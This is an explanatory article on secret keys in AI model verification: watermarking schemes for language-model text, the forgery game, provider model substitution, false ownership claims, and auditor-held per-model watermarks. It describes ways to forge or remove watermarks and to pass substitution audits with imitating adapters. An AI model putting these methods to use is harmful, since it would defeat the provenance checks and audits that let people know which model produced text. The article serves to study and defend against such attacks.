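# Secret keys in the verification of AI models, and how well they resist imitation

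## What is verified, who imitates it, and what is kept secret

Model verification is the task of determining which AI model produced a piece of content or runs behind an online service. It is needed because few users of a large language model have a copy of it. Most send requests to a company's servers, through a web page or an API (the interface other programs use to make the same requests), and receive text in return. The text carries no reliable sign of its origin, since anyone can retype it and other models write in much the same way.

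Some ways of detecting AI-generated text need no secret. A company could log everything its model writes and look up a disputed passage. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for marking AI-generated content, lists the obstacles: storage, coordination between companies, the exposure of private conversations, and models that anyone can download and run without a log. A classifier could instead judge a passage by its style, but researchers rarely report error rates below one in a thousand for such classifiers, even on limited test data, and OpenAI withdrew its own because of its low accuracy.

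Some verification schemes rely on a secret, such as a cryptographic key, the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set by training, also called its weights), or a list of test questions. The verifier, the person or program that decides whether an output or service comes from the claimed model, accepts only what is consistent with the secret. An impostor who lacks the secret should fail, but how much protection this gives depends on who the impostor is.

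### Three claims and their imitators

One claim to verify is that a particular text or picture came from model M. The imitator in this case is an outsider who wants to falsely attribute content to the company behind M. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses an open model to write text that denies historical events or promotes violence, then adds the company's keyed watermark, a statistical pattern in generated content that only a holder of the key can test for. The company then faces blame, and perhaps legal liability, for text its own model would have refused to write.

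When a provider claims that its API serves model M, the provider itself may be the imitator. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a provider can bill for one and serve another, a practice known as model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a Llama model that has 405 billion parameters with one that has 70 billion, or with a copy whose parameters are rounded to fewer bits. It adds that a provider may also reroute requests just to spread the load. The paper treats the auditor's question as a statistical test. Let $P_{spec}(y|x)$ be the probability that the advertised model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ the same probability for the service. The provider is honest if the two agree on every prompt the auditor might send, and a false positive is an accusation against an honest provider.

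There is fairly good evidence that customers do not always get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, in use across 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints at three of these services, counting each model sold by each reseller as one endpoint. Eleven failed a test that compared their answers on crafted questions with those of known models. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues do not call this proof, because an unstable service could also cause a gap in scores, and even a close match with some other model only supports the suspicion of a swap.

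The last claim, *this suspect model is a copy of M*, comes up when a developer accuses somebody of theft. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how such an accusation is judged. The accuser gives a judge a fingerprint, which is a secret question or set of questions to which one model gives a distinctive answer. The judge puts the questions to both models and upholds the accusation if both give enough of the distinctive answers. The suspect may cheat, but so may the accuser, by claiming a model that the suspect trained independently. A judge can make this harder by requiring the accuser to deposit a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the questions before the suspect's model exists, so that the accuser can't fit the questions to that model.

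Liu and colleagues got around even that by computing slight distortions of images that mislead most classifiers trained for the same task, and using the distorted images as the questions. In realistic settings, their false claims succeeded against every scheme they evaluated, and one of the models they falsely claimed was the commercial model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that false claims succeeded against some independent models even when the distortions were computed with one of the simplest known methods.

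The party with a reason to cheat differs from case to case, and in the ownership case it is the party that wrote the secret. A secret that stops one imitator may therefore not stop another. A company's watermark key can keep outsiders from forging its mark, but it doesn't help a customer who doubts the company, because, as Cai and colleagues point out, the same watermark may cover several different models behind one API.

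### Tokens, sampling and logprobs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has around 100,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the logarithms of these probabilities are called logprobs. For three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logprobs are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities. The software appends the sampled token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

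A verifier cannot simply run M again and compare the outputs, because sampling produces different text each time for the same prompt. Cai and colleagues tried to remove this randomness by always choosing the most likely token. They ran 100 prompts through two small open models, locally and through several API services, and the outputs still never matched exactly, probably because of small numerical differences between hardware and software set-ups. Logprobs are a much stronger basis for a check than text, because they show the probabilities behind each choice of token. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 logprobs at each step, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

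### Keys, tags and signatures

Cryptographers have dealt with imitation for decades, and model verification uses their tools. One such tool is a pseudorandom function $F$, which takes a secret key $K$ and an input and returns a string of fixed length. The same key and input always give the same string. An observer without the key who picks the inputs and sees the results has no practical way to tell $F_K$ from a function whose values were all chosen by coin tosses.

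A message authentication code, or MAC, lets two parties who share a key recognise each other's messages. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and sends the message and tag together. The receiver recomputes the tag with their own copy of the key and accepts if the two tags match. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Message Authentication*, a textbook chapter, prove that a pseudorandom function makes a good MAC if its output serves as the tag. When tags are $\tau$ bits long and the forger gets $q_v$ attempts, the chance that any attempt succeeds is at most

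$$\varepsilon + \frac{q_v}{2^{\tau}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how well a program of comparable speed can tell $F$ from a truly random function. The second term is plain luck. If the tags really were coin tosses, each guess at the tag of a new message would be right with probability $1/2^{\tau}$. A million guesses at a 32-bit tag therefore have about one chance in 4,300 of succeeding, and a million guesses at a 128-bit tag have essentially none.

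Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, which is a problem if the two parties have a dispute. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check a signature but nobody can feasibly produce one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the idea in 1976. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) defined security for such schemes and built one in which forging is provably as hard as factoring large numbers. Attestation relies on the same idea, with a key inside a chip signing a statement of what software the chip is running.

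The algorithms for all of this are deliberately public and appear in textbooks. This follows a principle from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern wording, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs also required that keys be easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from these two requirements that any secret is a place where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

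A secret key meets that standard much better than a secret method, because a key can be a short random string that its owner replaces after a leak. When a method leaks, through former staff or the product's behaviour, its owner has to invent a new one. The distinction is not always obvious in practice. For example, an auditor might catch substituted models with a handful of clever questions. The auditor has a secret method if providers could pass as soon as they learned what kind of question to expect, but something closer to a key if the recipe for the questions is public and only the random draw is hidden. Aremu and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs by assuming an attacker who knows the watermarking method and its settings but not the keys.

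### The forgery game

To make "hard to imitate" precise, we have to specify what the imitator may do and what counts as success. Cryptographers specify both by describing a game. The game below is Bellare and Rogaway's game for MACs, with a generative model in place of the message sender.

1. The defender draws a key at random and gives it to the generator and to the verifier. The adversary knows everything about the scheme except the key.
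2. The adversary makes some number of generator queries. In each, it sends a prompt to the genuine model and gets back a genuine, marked output.
3. It also makes some number of verifier queries. In each, it submits a candidate of its own to the checking tool, which returns accept, reject or a score. An adaptive adversary chooses every query, of either kind, in the light of the answers so far.
4. The adversary wins if the verifier ever accepts a candidate that is new, meaning that the generator had not already supplied it.

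The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning, taken over the random choice of key and all other randomness. A scheme resists forgery if every adversary with realistic resources has a tiny advantage.

A forger can win without finding the key. Bellare and Rogaway write that "Forgery is what counts, not key recovery", and illustrate this with a faulty MAC. The MAC splits a message into blocks, applies $F_K$ to each block, and combines the results with XOR, a bitwise operation that gives all zeros when its two inputs are equal. A message that consists of the same block twice therefore always has the all-zero tag. However good $F$ is, a forger can submit this message and tag without querying the generator or knowing anything about the key.

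A forged message also doesn't have to make sense. Goldwasser and colleagues rank the ways of breaking a signature scheme, from computing the secret key down to existential forgery, where the adversary gets a valid signature on at least one message but can't control which, so the message may be gibberish. They require a scheme to resist even existential forgery. Aremu and colleagues use a narrower definition of forgery, in which the adversary succeeds only with harmful text that the provider's model would refuse to write. This definition fits the concern about the provider's reputation. But a scheme could do well under it and still allow forgeries of harmless text, which would matter to anyone who relied on the scheme to establish authorship, for example.

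The definition of a forgery also depends on which texts count as new. In the classical game, an adversary cannot win by replaying a message it has seen, but a message with one character changed counts as new. This rule is too strict for text that people quote and edit, because a verifier that tolerates small edits would fail immediately. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) therefore counts a text as a forgery only if it is far, by some stated measure, from every output the adversary has seen. This leaves a grey area, because adding one "not" to a genuine paragraph can reverse its meaning while keeping it very close to the original.

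The other two claims can be described as the same game. When an auditor checks which model a service runs, the candidate is a series of answers, and the provider wins if the auditor accepts answers from a different model. In an ownership dispute, the candidate is the accusation, and a false accuser wins if the judge upholds it against an independently trained model.

Schemes differ in how much access an adversary can have and still fail. The weakest adversary usually worth planning for is the passive observer, who sees genuine outputs but cannot influence them. Anyone who reads text that a model's users have posted online is a passive observer.

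The next adversary has generator queries, so it can pick the prompts, as any paying customer of an API can. This can make forgery possible. Suppose the designer of the faulty MAC repairs it by attaching to each block its position in the message. The all-zero trick no longer works, but a forger can ask for the tags of three two-block messages, $a_1a_2$, $a_1b_2$ and $b_1a_2$, and XOR them together. The contributions of $a_1$ and $a_2$ cancel, leaving the correct tag for $b_1b_2$, a message the forger never asked about.

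With verifier queries, the adversary can test its guesses. How much this helps depends on how the verifier reacts. Bellare and Rogaway observe that the forger gets only one attempt if the verifier cuts the connection after a bad tag, but can make a great many if it ignores bad tags and responds visibly to good ones. *The Power of Verification Queries in Message Authentication and Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin, 2004) showed that security against one attempt does not in general imply security against many, contrary to what cryptographers had widely believed. The implication does hold for schemes that meet a stricter definition, under which even a new tag on an already tagged message counts as a forgery. Publishing a verification key amounts to giving everybody unlimited verifier queries.

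Lin and colleagues require their secret-key watermarks to withstand an adversary who can query both the generator and the detector, the equivalent of the standard adversary for a message authentication code (MAC). Aremu and colleagues give their attacker unlimited generator queries but no access to the detector, so their results do not cover cases where a company lets the public query its detector.

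The strongest adversary has full access to the weights. It can run the model in private as often as it likes and read any secret the weights contain, although a key that the defender stores elsewhere may remain secret. A provider that serves an openly published model has this access from the start. The order in the middle of this ladder is partly convention, since generator queries and verifier queries are different powers and neither includes the other. The false accuser in the experiments of Liu and colleagues doesn't fit on the ladder. It had no access to the model it claimed to own, and its claim succeeded because it had chosen the questions.

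### Forgery and removal

Removal is the opposite attack, in which somebody alters a genuine output or model until verification fails. For example, a student might disguise a machine-written essay, or a thief might retrain a stolen model. Querying the verifier can help with removal too. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of an author who keeps editing an AI-generated submission and running it through a public detector until the detector finds nothing.

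This section concerns forgery, and how well a scheme resists forgery does not indicate how well it resists removal, or vice versa. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a geometric pattern that a model's final layers impose on its logprobs. Known methods of forging the pattern are impractical for large models, but modifying the logprobs is enough to erase it. Much of the work on watermarks focuses instead on preventing removal. Lin and colleagues point out that the usual definitions let someone trying to remove a watermark query both the generator and the verifier, but protect against false positives only from people who act independently of the keys, as an honest human writer would. That protection does not cover someone who studies marked outputs in order to frame the model's owner.

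Defences against the two attacks can also interfere with each other. The judge in an ownership dispute has to decide what share of the distinctive answers a suspect model must give before the accusation stands. According to Liu and colleagues, a high threshold makes false claims difficult, but a thief can get below it by slightly altering the stolen model. A low threshold makes it harder for the thief to escape, but a developer who copied nothing may exceed it by accident.

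## The case for a secret key in the choice of words

A message authentication code needs a separate tag, but ordinary text has nowhere to keep one, and the tag is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. Designers of keyed watermarks therefore put the evidence in the choice of words. At many points in a text, several next words would do about equally well, and a secret key can determine which one the software picks. One choice is very weak evidence of where the text came from, but a few hundred together can be very strong evidence.

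The people who build these watermarks believe they can publish the whole method as long as the key stays secret. Google DeepMind did this with the watermark in Google's Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) described it step by step in *Nature*, and the company released the code the same week (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Someone who has read the paper and the code knows how the scheme picks words but can't tell which words a particular key favours.

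This approach is also practical. The watermark changes only the sampling step, so the company doesn't have to retrain its model. Checking a text takes little compute, because the detector needs only the text and the key. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the detector as a function $\text{Detect}_k(x_1, \dots, x_T)$ that returns 1 for marked text and 0 otherwise, with no access to the model or the prompt. This is useful because whoever finds a suspicious text usually doesn't know what prompt produced it. The false-positive rate can also be calculated, whereas the error rate of a classifier that judges style has to be measured on examples.

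In all the best-known schemes, the software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function before choosing each token. The result is a seed, a number the software uses to compute a random-looking value for every token in the vocabulary. It then leans towards tokens with favourable values. A detector with the key can recompute these values from the text alone and check whether the text contains too many favourable tokens to be a coincidence.

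### Green lists

The simplest way to lean towards some tokens comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new token, the software goes through four steps:

1. It runs the model to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
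3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax to the new logits and samples a token.

If three tokens again have logits of 2, 1 and 0, only the second is green, and $\delta$ is 2, the second token's logit rises from 1 to 3 and its probability from 0.24 to 0.71. If the first token's logit were 10 instead, that token would still have a probability of 0.999 despite being red. The bias therefore has a strong effect where several words would fit and almost none where only one would. The same paper first describes a version that bans red tokens outright, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

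To check a text, the detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. Let $G$ be that count and $T$ the total number of tokens. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will hit green tokens a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, so the detector computes how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones, and half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked text would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. So $z = 40/7.07 \approx 5.7$, and the chance of an unmarked text scoring this high is roughly one in a hundred million.

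Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text marked when $z$ is above 4, which takes at least 129 green tokens out of 200. This gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, so a service that checked a million human essays would wrongly flag about 30 of them. The calculation also assumes that each token is an independent coin toss, which isn't true of repetitive text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one coin toss. Counting each repeated sequence only once fixes this.

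In the main experiment, OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, continued about 500 news-like passages for some 200 tokens each. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, the marked texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold. With $\delta = 1$, 77% did. Most of the misses were texts with low entropy, meaning that the model gave nearly all the probability to one token at each step. One of these texts, with a $z$ of −1.1, reproduced part of a sports report word for word. A watermark of this kind can't do much in such cases, because it works by influencing the choice between words and there were almost no alternatives.

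The basic version of the green-list method uses no secret key. Anyone who knows the public hash function can work out the lists, which makes checking easy but also lets a forger write with green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore also describe a private mode, in which the function that produces the seed takes a secret key as an input. An outsider then knows that green lists exist but not which tokens are on them.

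The designer also has to decide how many preceding tokens go into the seed. If it is only one, the same word always produces the same green list for the next position, and an outsider with enough marked text could tabulate which words follow it unusually often. A longer window makes this much harder because there are many more combinations to tabulate. But with a window of five, changing one word also changes the lists for the next five positions, so light editing does more damage to the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three tokens for the simple version of their scheme. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant with no window, which uses one fixed green list for the whole text and treats that list as the secret key.

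### Aaronson's Gumbel sampling

Green lists alter the model's probabilities, so a strong mark can make the text worse. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, found a way to avoid this. He outlined it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022 and gave the formula a few months later on the podcast AXRP (2023).

Suppose the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$. The pseudorandom function supplies a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

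$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

For an unlikely token, the exponent $1/p_i$ is large, so the token is chosen only if its $r_i$ is very close to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and $r$ values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The formula gives 0.36, 0.12 and 0.31, so the first token is chosen. If the third token's $r$ had been 0.95, its result would have been 0.57 and it would have been chosen.

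The surprising part is that token $i$ wins with a probability of exactly $p_i$, as far as anyone without the key can tell. The proof is short. If $r_i$ is uniformly random, the chance that $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is below some number $x$ is $x^{p_i}$. The chance that all the other tokens fall below $x$ is the product of their own terms, which is $x^{1-p_i}$ because the probabilities add up to 1. The probability that token $i$ comes out on top is therefore

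$$\int_0^1 p_i\,x^{p_i - 1}\,x^{1 - p_i}\,dx = \int_0^1 p_i\,dx = p_i$$

So the key decides which token appears on each occasion, but it doesn't make any token more or less likely overall. (The name comes from the Gumbel distribution, which appears when one writes the same rule with logarithms.)

The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, so it can recompute $r$ for each token that appeared but not the model's probabilities. It adds up $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$, a term that is large when $r$ is close to 1, over the whole text. In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that at every step the model gave two tokens a probability of one half each. The software always chose the one with the larger $r$, which raises the average contribution to 1.5. Over 200 tokens, the marked text scores about 300, while unmarked text scores about 200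 with a standard deviation of 14. The marked text therefore scores about seven standard deviations above chance, even though the software chose each token with the probability the model gave it.

This signal depends entirely on entropy. On AXRP, Aaronson gave the example of "The ball rolls down the", after which the model is more than 99% sure of "hill", so that word carries hardly any evidence. If the average entropy per token is $H$ and the acceptable error rate is $\alpha$, the number of tokens that the detector needs grows like

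$$\frac{1}{H^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length of text required, but halving the entropy of the model's word choices quadruples it. This could become a bigger problem as models improve, since Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token. In 2022, a prototype by OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner needed a few hundred tokens.

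Aaronson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why OpenAI shouldn't just publish the key. Aaronson agreed that it could, and that everyone could then run their own detector. But a published key would make the watermark easier to remove and to forge, and he concluded that the key has to be secret if the watermark is meant to help against forgery. He also pointed out that a user can more easily prove that ChatGPT said something by linking to a copy of the conversation on OpenAI's server. A watermark is useful for text that turns up without such a link.

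OpenAI never deployed the scheme. In late 2025, Aaronson said in *Theory and AI Alignment* that one reason was the company's fear that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. He describes the scheme Google deployed as extremely similar to his.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Google's scheme, SynthID-Text, also uses the model's own probabilities, but it picks the next token by a knockout tournament. A version with three rounds works like this:

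1. The software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens.
2. From the seed it gives every token in the vocabulary three scores, one for each round. Each score is 0 or 1, like the toss of a coin.
3. It draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token may be drawn more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random, and in each pair the token with the higher first-round score goes through. A random draw settles ties.
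5. The four winners meet in pairs and compete on their second-round scores, and the last two compete on their third-round scores. The software writes the winner.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Held literally, such a tournament would need over a billion candidates for every token, but a formula can replace the drawing. If $g_i$ is the score of token $i$ in a given round, and $G$ is now the total probability of all tokens that score 1, then a round changes the probability of token $i$ from $p_i$ to

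$$p_i' = p_i\,(1 + g_i - G)$$

Suppose that, of the three tokens with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, only the second scores 1. Then $G$ is 0.24, and the probabilities after the round are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The second token gains probability here, but it would lose some if the scores were reversed. Since $g_i$ and $G$ both average one half over all possible scores, the gains and losses cancel, and each token's average probability equals the one the model gave it.

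The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. For an unmarked text of 200 tokens, this is like averaging 6,000 coin tosses, 30 for each token, so the result should be very close to 0.5. An average of 0.53 would be more than four standard deviations too high. In tests on several open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling at the same text length, especially when the models were fairly certain of their next tokens. Each further round adds less than the one before, because every round uses up some of the available entropy.

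The strongest evidence that such a watermark is practical comes from a test on Gemini. Google sent a random share of real requests to a watermarked version of the model and an equal share to an unmarked one, then compared users' feedback on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Few users click those buttons, so this comparison would probably miss subtle changes. But a smaller study, in which raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, also found no difference. On an open model with 7 billion parameters, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57%.

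This evidence covers quality, speed and detection, but it doesn't show that an outsider can't produce the mark. Dathathri and colleagues list "stealing, spoofing and scrubbing attacks" among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. Companies have adopted the approach despite these weaknesses. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, Anthropic's watermark for its Claude models also combines a secret key with recent tokens to bias the sampling.

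### Undetectable watermarks

Gumbel sampling preserves the model's probabilities for any one token, but an outsider can still notice it. The seed depends only on the key and the last few tokens, so the same prompt leads to the same seed, the same winning token and eventually the same answer. A user who asked for a poem a hundred times and got a hundred identical poems would know that the choice of words wasn't random. Aaronson suggested mixing in some genuine randomness, which weakens the mark. SynthID-Text draws its candidates at random, so its answers vary, but it favours the same tokens whenever the same four tokens come before them. The standard version guarantees unbiased probabilities only within a single response, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the variety between responses.

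In 2023 the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a much stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can efficiently tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after sending as many prompts as they like and choosing each based on earlier answers. Green lists fail this test because they change the probabilities of individual tokens.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir also showed how to meet the standard. Their generator treats text as a string of bits and starts each answer with ordinary random sampling, until the opening contains so much randomness that it will practically never occur again. The opening and the key then serve as the seed for the rest of the answer. For each later bit, the generator computes a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 from the seed and writes a 1 if the number is below the model's probability of a 1. Because the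 seed practically never repeats, no pattern builds up across answers. The detector isn't given the point where the opening ended, so it tries different stretches of the text as possible seeds and checks whether the resulting numbers fit the bits that follow.

An undetectable watermark can't noticeably harm the quality of the text, because any efficient test that revealed the harm would also reveal the watermark. An outsider also can't learn the mark by counting words. But undetectability alone doesn't show that the mark can't be copied.

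Undetectability doesn't rule out a successful forger. One might try to prove that it does by turning a forger into a detector. The detector would give the forger some of the model's answers, let it produce a forgery, and check whether the forgery passes. If it does, the model must have been marked. But that check requires the secret key, and the definition of undetectability only covers people who don't have the key.

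A useful detector has to recognise a marked passage inside a longer document, because people quote and paste text. A forger can therefore ask the model for a few harmless marked paragraphs, add a page of their own, and submit the result. If the detector gives one verdict for the whole document, it accepts a page that the model never wrote. Reporting exactly which passage carries the mark would expose this trick, but undetectability is a property of the generator only, so it does not guarantee that the detector reports this.

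A mark can also be easy to see but hard to forge. For example, a company could print a message authentication code at the end of every answer. Readers would see that the text was marked, but only someone with the key could produce a valid code for a new text.

Resistance to forgery therefore needs its own definition, such as the forgery game. Aremu and colleagues point out that green lists and the other watermarks in common use are not guaranteed to resist forgery in this sense, and they forged several of them by training a model on marked text. For these schemes, we can only measure by experiment how much the secrecy of the key hinders forgers.

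### A key for each model

A watermark shared by all of a company's models can't reveal whether the company has substituted one model for another. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUMMARK, a system that gives each model its own watermark and gives the key to an outside auditor.

SUMMARK puts the mark in the reasoning summary. Many services now have their models reason at length before answering, hide the reasoning, and show the user a short summary of it. The wording of a summary is fairly flexible, while the answer to a mathematics problem may leave little room for a mark. Customers also care more about the quality of the answer than about the quality of the summary.

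Before the service goes live, the auditor gets access to each model that the provider plans to offer and prepares three things:

- *A secret vocabulary set.* From the key, the auditor derives a set of tokens $G_m$ for each model $m$. In the experiments each set contained about 30% of the vocabulary, and any two sets shared at most 30% of their tokens.
- *An adapter.* This is a small set of additional weights that the auditor trains while leaving the model itself unchanged. The training rewards summaries that resemble good reference summaries and use many tokens from the model's own set. It also penalises the adapter if any other model's set is nearly as prominent.
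- *A threshold.* The auditor generates genuine summaries with the adapter switched on, and records how many tokens from $G_m$ they usually contain.

When the service is running, the provider switches on the adapter of the advertised model each time it writes a summary. The auditor sees only the summary and the name of that model. If the summary $s$ contains $C_m(s)$ tokens from the secret set, its score is

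$$Z_m(s) = \frac{C_m(s) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. This looks like the green-list statistic, but the comparison is the other way round. The green-list test measures how far a text is from unmarked writing, and a high score means that it is marked. In SUMMARK a genuine summary scores around zero, and a low score suggests that some other model wrote it. The auditor sets the threshold so that only 1% of genuine summaries fall below it, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1%.

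The scheme assumes that the provider uses the adapter on every request but cannot extract the key, the vocabulary sets or the adapter's weights. A provider that learned $G_m$ could raise the logits of those tokens in a cheaper model, as the green-list method does, and pass the test. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the auditor could host the adapter, or that a protected wrapper could surround it on the provider's machines. They do not build either, so the security of SUMMARK depends on a component that someone else has to supply.

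A provider might also pass the test by running the genuine model only for the summary and letting a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the test can't show which model wrote the answer without some further link between the answer and the summary.

SUMMARK was tested on four small open models: three Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. The tests covered seven substitutions, such as serving the smallest Qwen model under the name of the largest. Half of the summaries came from the substitute, and the auditor judged each summary separately. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SUMMARK caught on average 99.94% of the substituted summaries on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100.0% on programming tasks. Its worst result was 87.4%, on general questions, when the smallest Qwen model replaced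 the largest.

The secret sets seem to be responsible for this. The best of three ordinary text classifiers caught 87% of the substituted mathematics summaries and 75% of the programming ones, but no classifier got above 55% on general questions. When the researchers marked the mathematics summaries with Gumbel or SynthID instead, neither shared mark caught more than 12.5% for any pair of models. SUMMARK also caught more than 99% of the summaries from substitutes left out of its training, which matters because an auditor can't guess in advance which model a provider will substitute.

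Detection was less reliable under harder conditions. In a separate experiment on mathematics with less training data, the detection rate was 99.9% with four enrolled models, but 75% with eight and 82% with twelve. SUMMARK can also be trained with an additional term to detect when the provider serves a copy of the advertised model with its weights rounded to 8 bits. With this term, it flagged between 4% and 45% of the summaries from such copies for the smallest Qwen model, depending on the type of question, and more than 91% for the other three models.

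Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried to forge the mark, as a provider might, using only summaries that the genuine model had written. In one attack, they estimated which tokens were in the secret set and made the substitute more likely to choose them. In the other, they trained an adapter for the substitute to imitate the genuine summaries, without estimating the set. The table gives the share of forged summaries that the auditor accepted on mathematics problems, at the same 1% threshold.

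| Model advertised | Model served | Estimating the secret set | Training an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | 0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | 0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | 0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 21.1% |

Estimating the set worked 4% of the time on average and at most 22%. Training an imitator worked about 17% of the time on average, and 63% of the time when a Qwen model imitated the Llama model of the same size. The imitator did not need the key, which fits Bellare and Rogaway's warning that forgery is what counts. The two attacks succeeded on different pairs of models, so the averages slightly overstate the strength of the defence. A provider that used the better attack for each pair would have had about 20% of its summaries accepted.

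These rates are for single summaries, but an auditor can collect many. Out of 20 summaries from an honest provider, the auditor should expect to reject none or perhaps one. Even in the worst case in the table, about seven of the 20 would fail. To pass this audit, a provider would need a much better imitation, or would have to substitute the cheaper model on only a small share of requests and so save less money.

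## The case for using the model's own parameters as the key

A company has to set up a watermark in advance and run extra software on every request. Finlayson and colleagues (ICLR 2026) propose a key that needs neither. The last layers of a language model confine its logprobs to a geometric shape that differs from model to model. The parameters of those layers can therefore serve as a secret key, and any company that keeps its model's weights private already has one.

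The shape is present in the logprobs for every token, whereas a green-list detector needs a couple of hundred tokens. It also doesn't depend on entropy, because the logprobs of unlikely tokens carry it too. But the text alone doesn't contain the shape, so the method can't be used on an essay or a screenshot. It suits records of API traffic, which can include the logprobs alongside the text.

### From a sphere to an ellipse

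At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, called the hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096. The model then turns these numbers into logits in two steps:

1. *Normalisation.* The model divides the list by its root mean square. Treated as a vector, the list now has the same length whatever the original numbers were. If we take that length to be 1, every normalised hidden state $\hat{x}$ lies on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions.
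2. *The output layer.* The model multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Some models first stretch each coordinate by a factor $\gamma$ and add a constant $\beta$, so the logits are $z = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

The second step stretches and rotates the sphere, which makes it an ellipse (strictly, an ellipsoid). Suppose a tiny model has $d = 2$ and a vocabulary of three tokens, and turns the normalised hidden state $(a, b)$ into the logits $2a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Since $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, all its outputs satisfy two equations:

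$$z_3 = \frac{z_1}{2} + z_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{z_1}{2}\right)^2 + z_2^2 = 1$$

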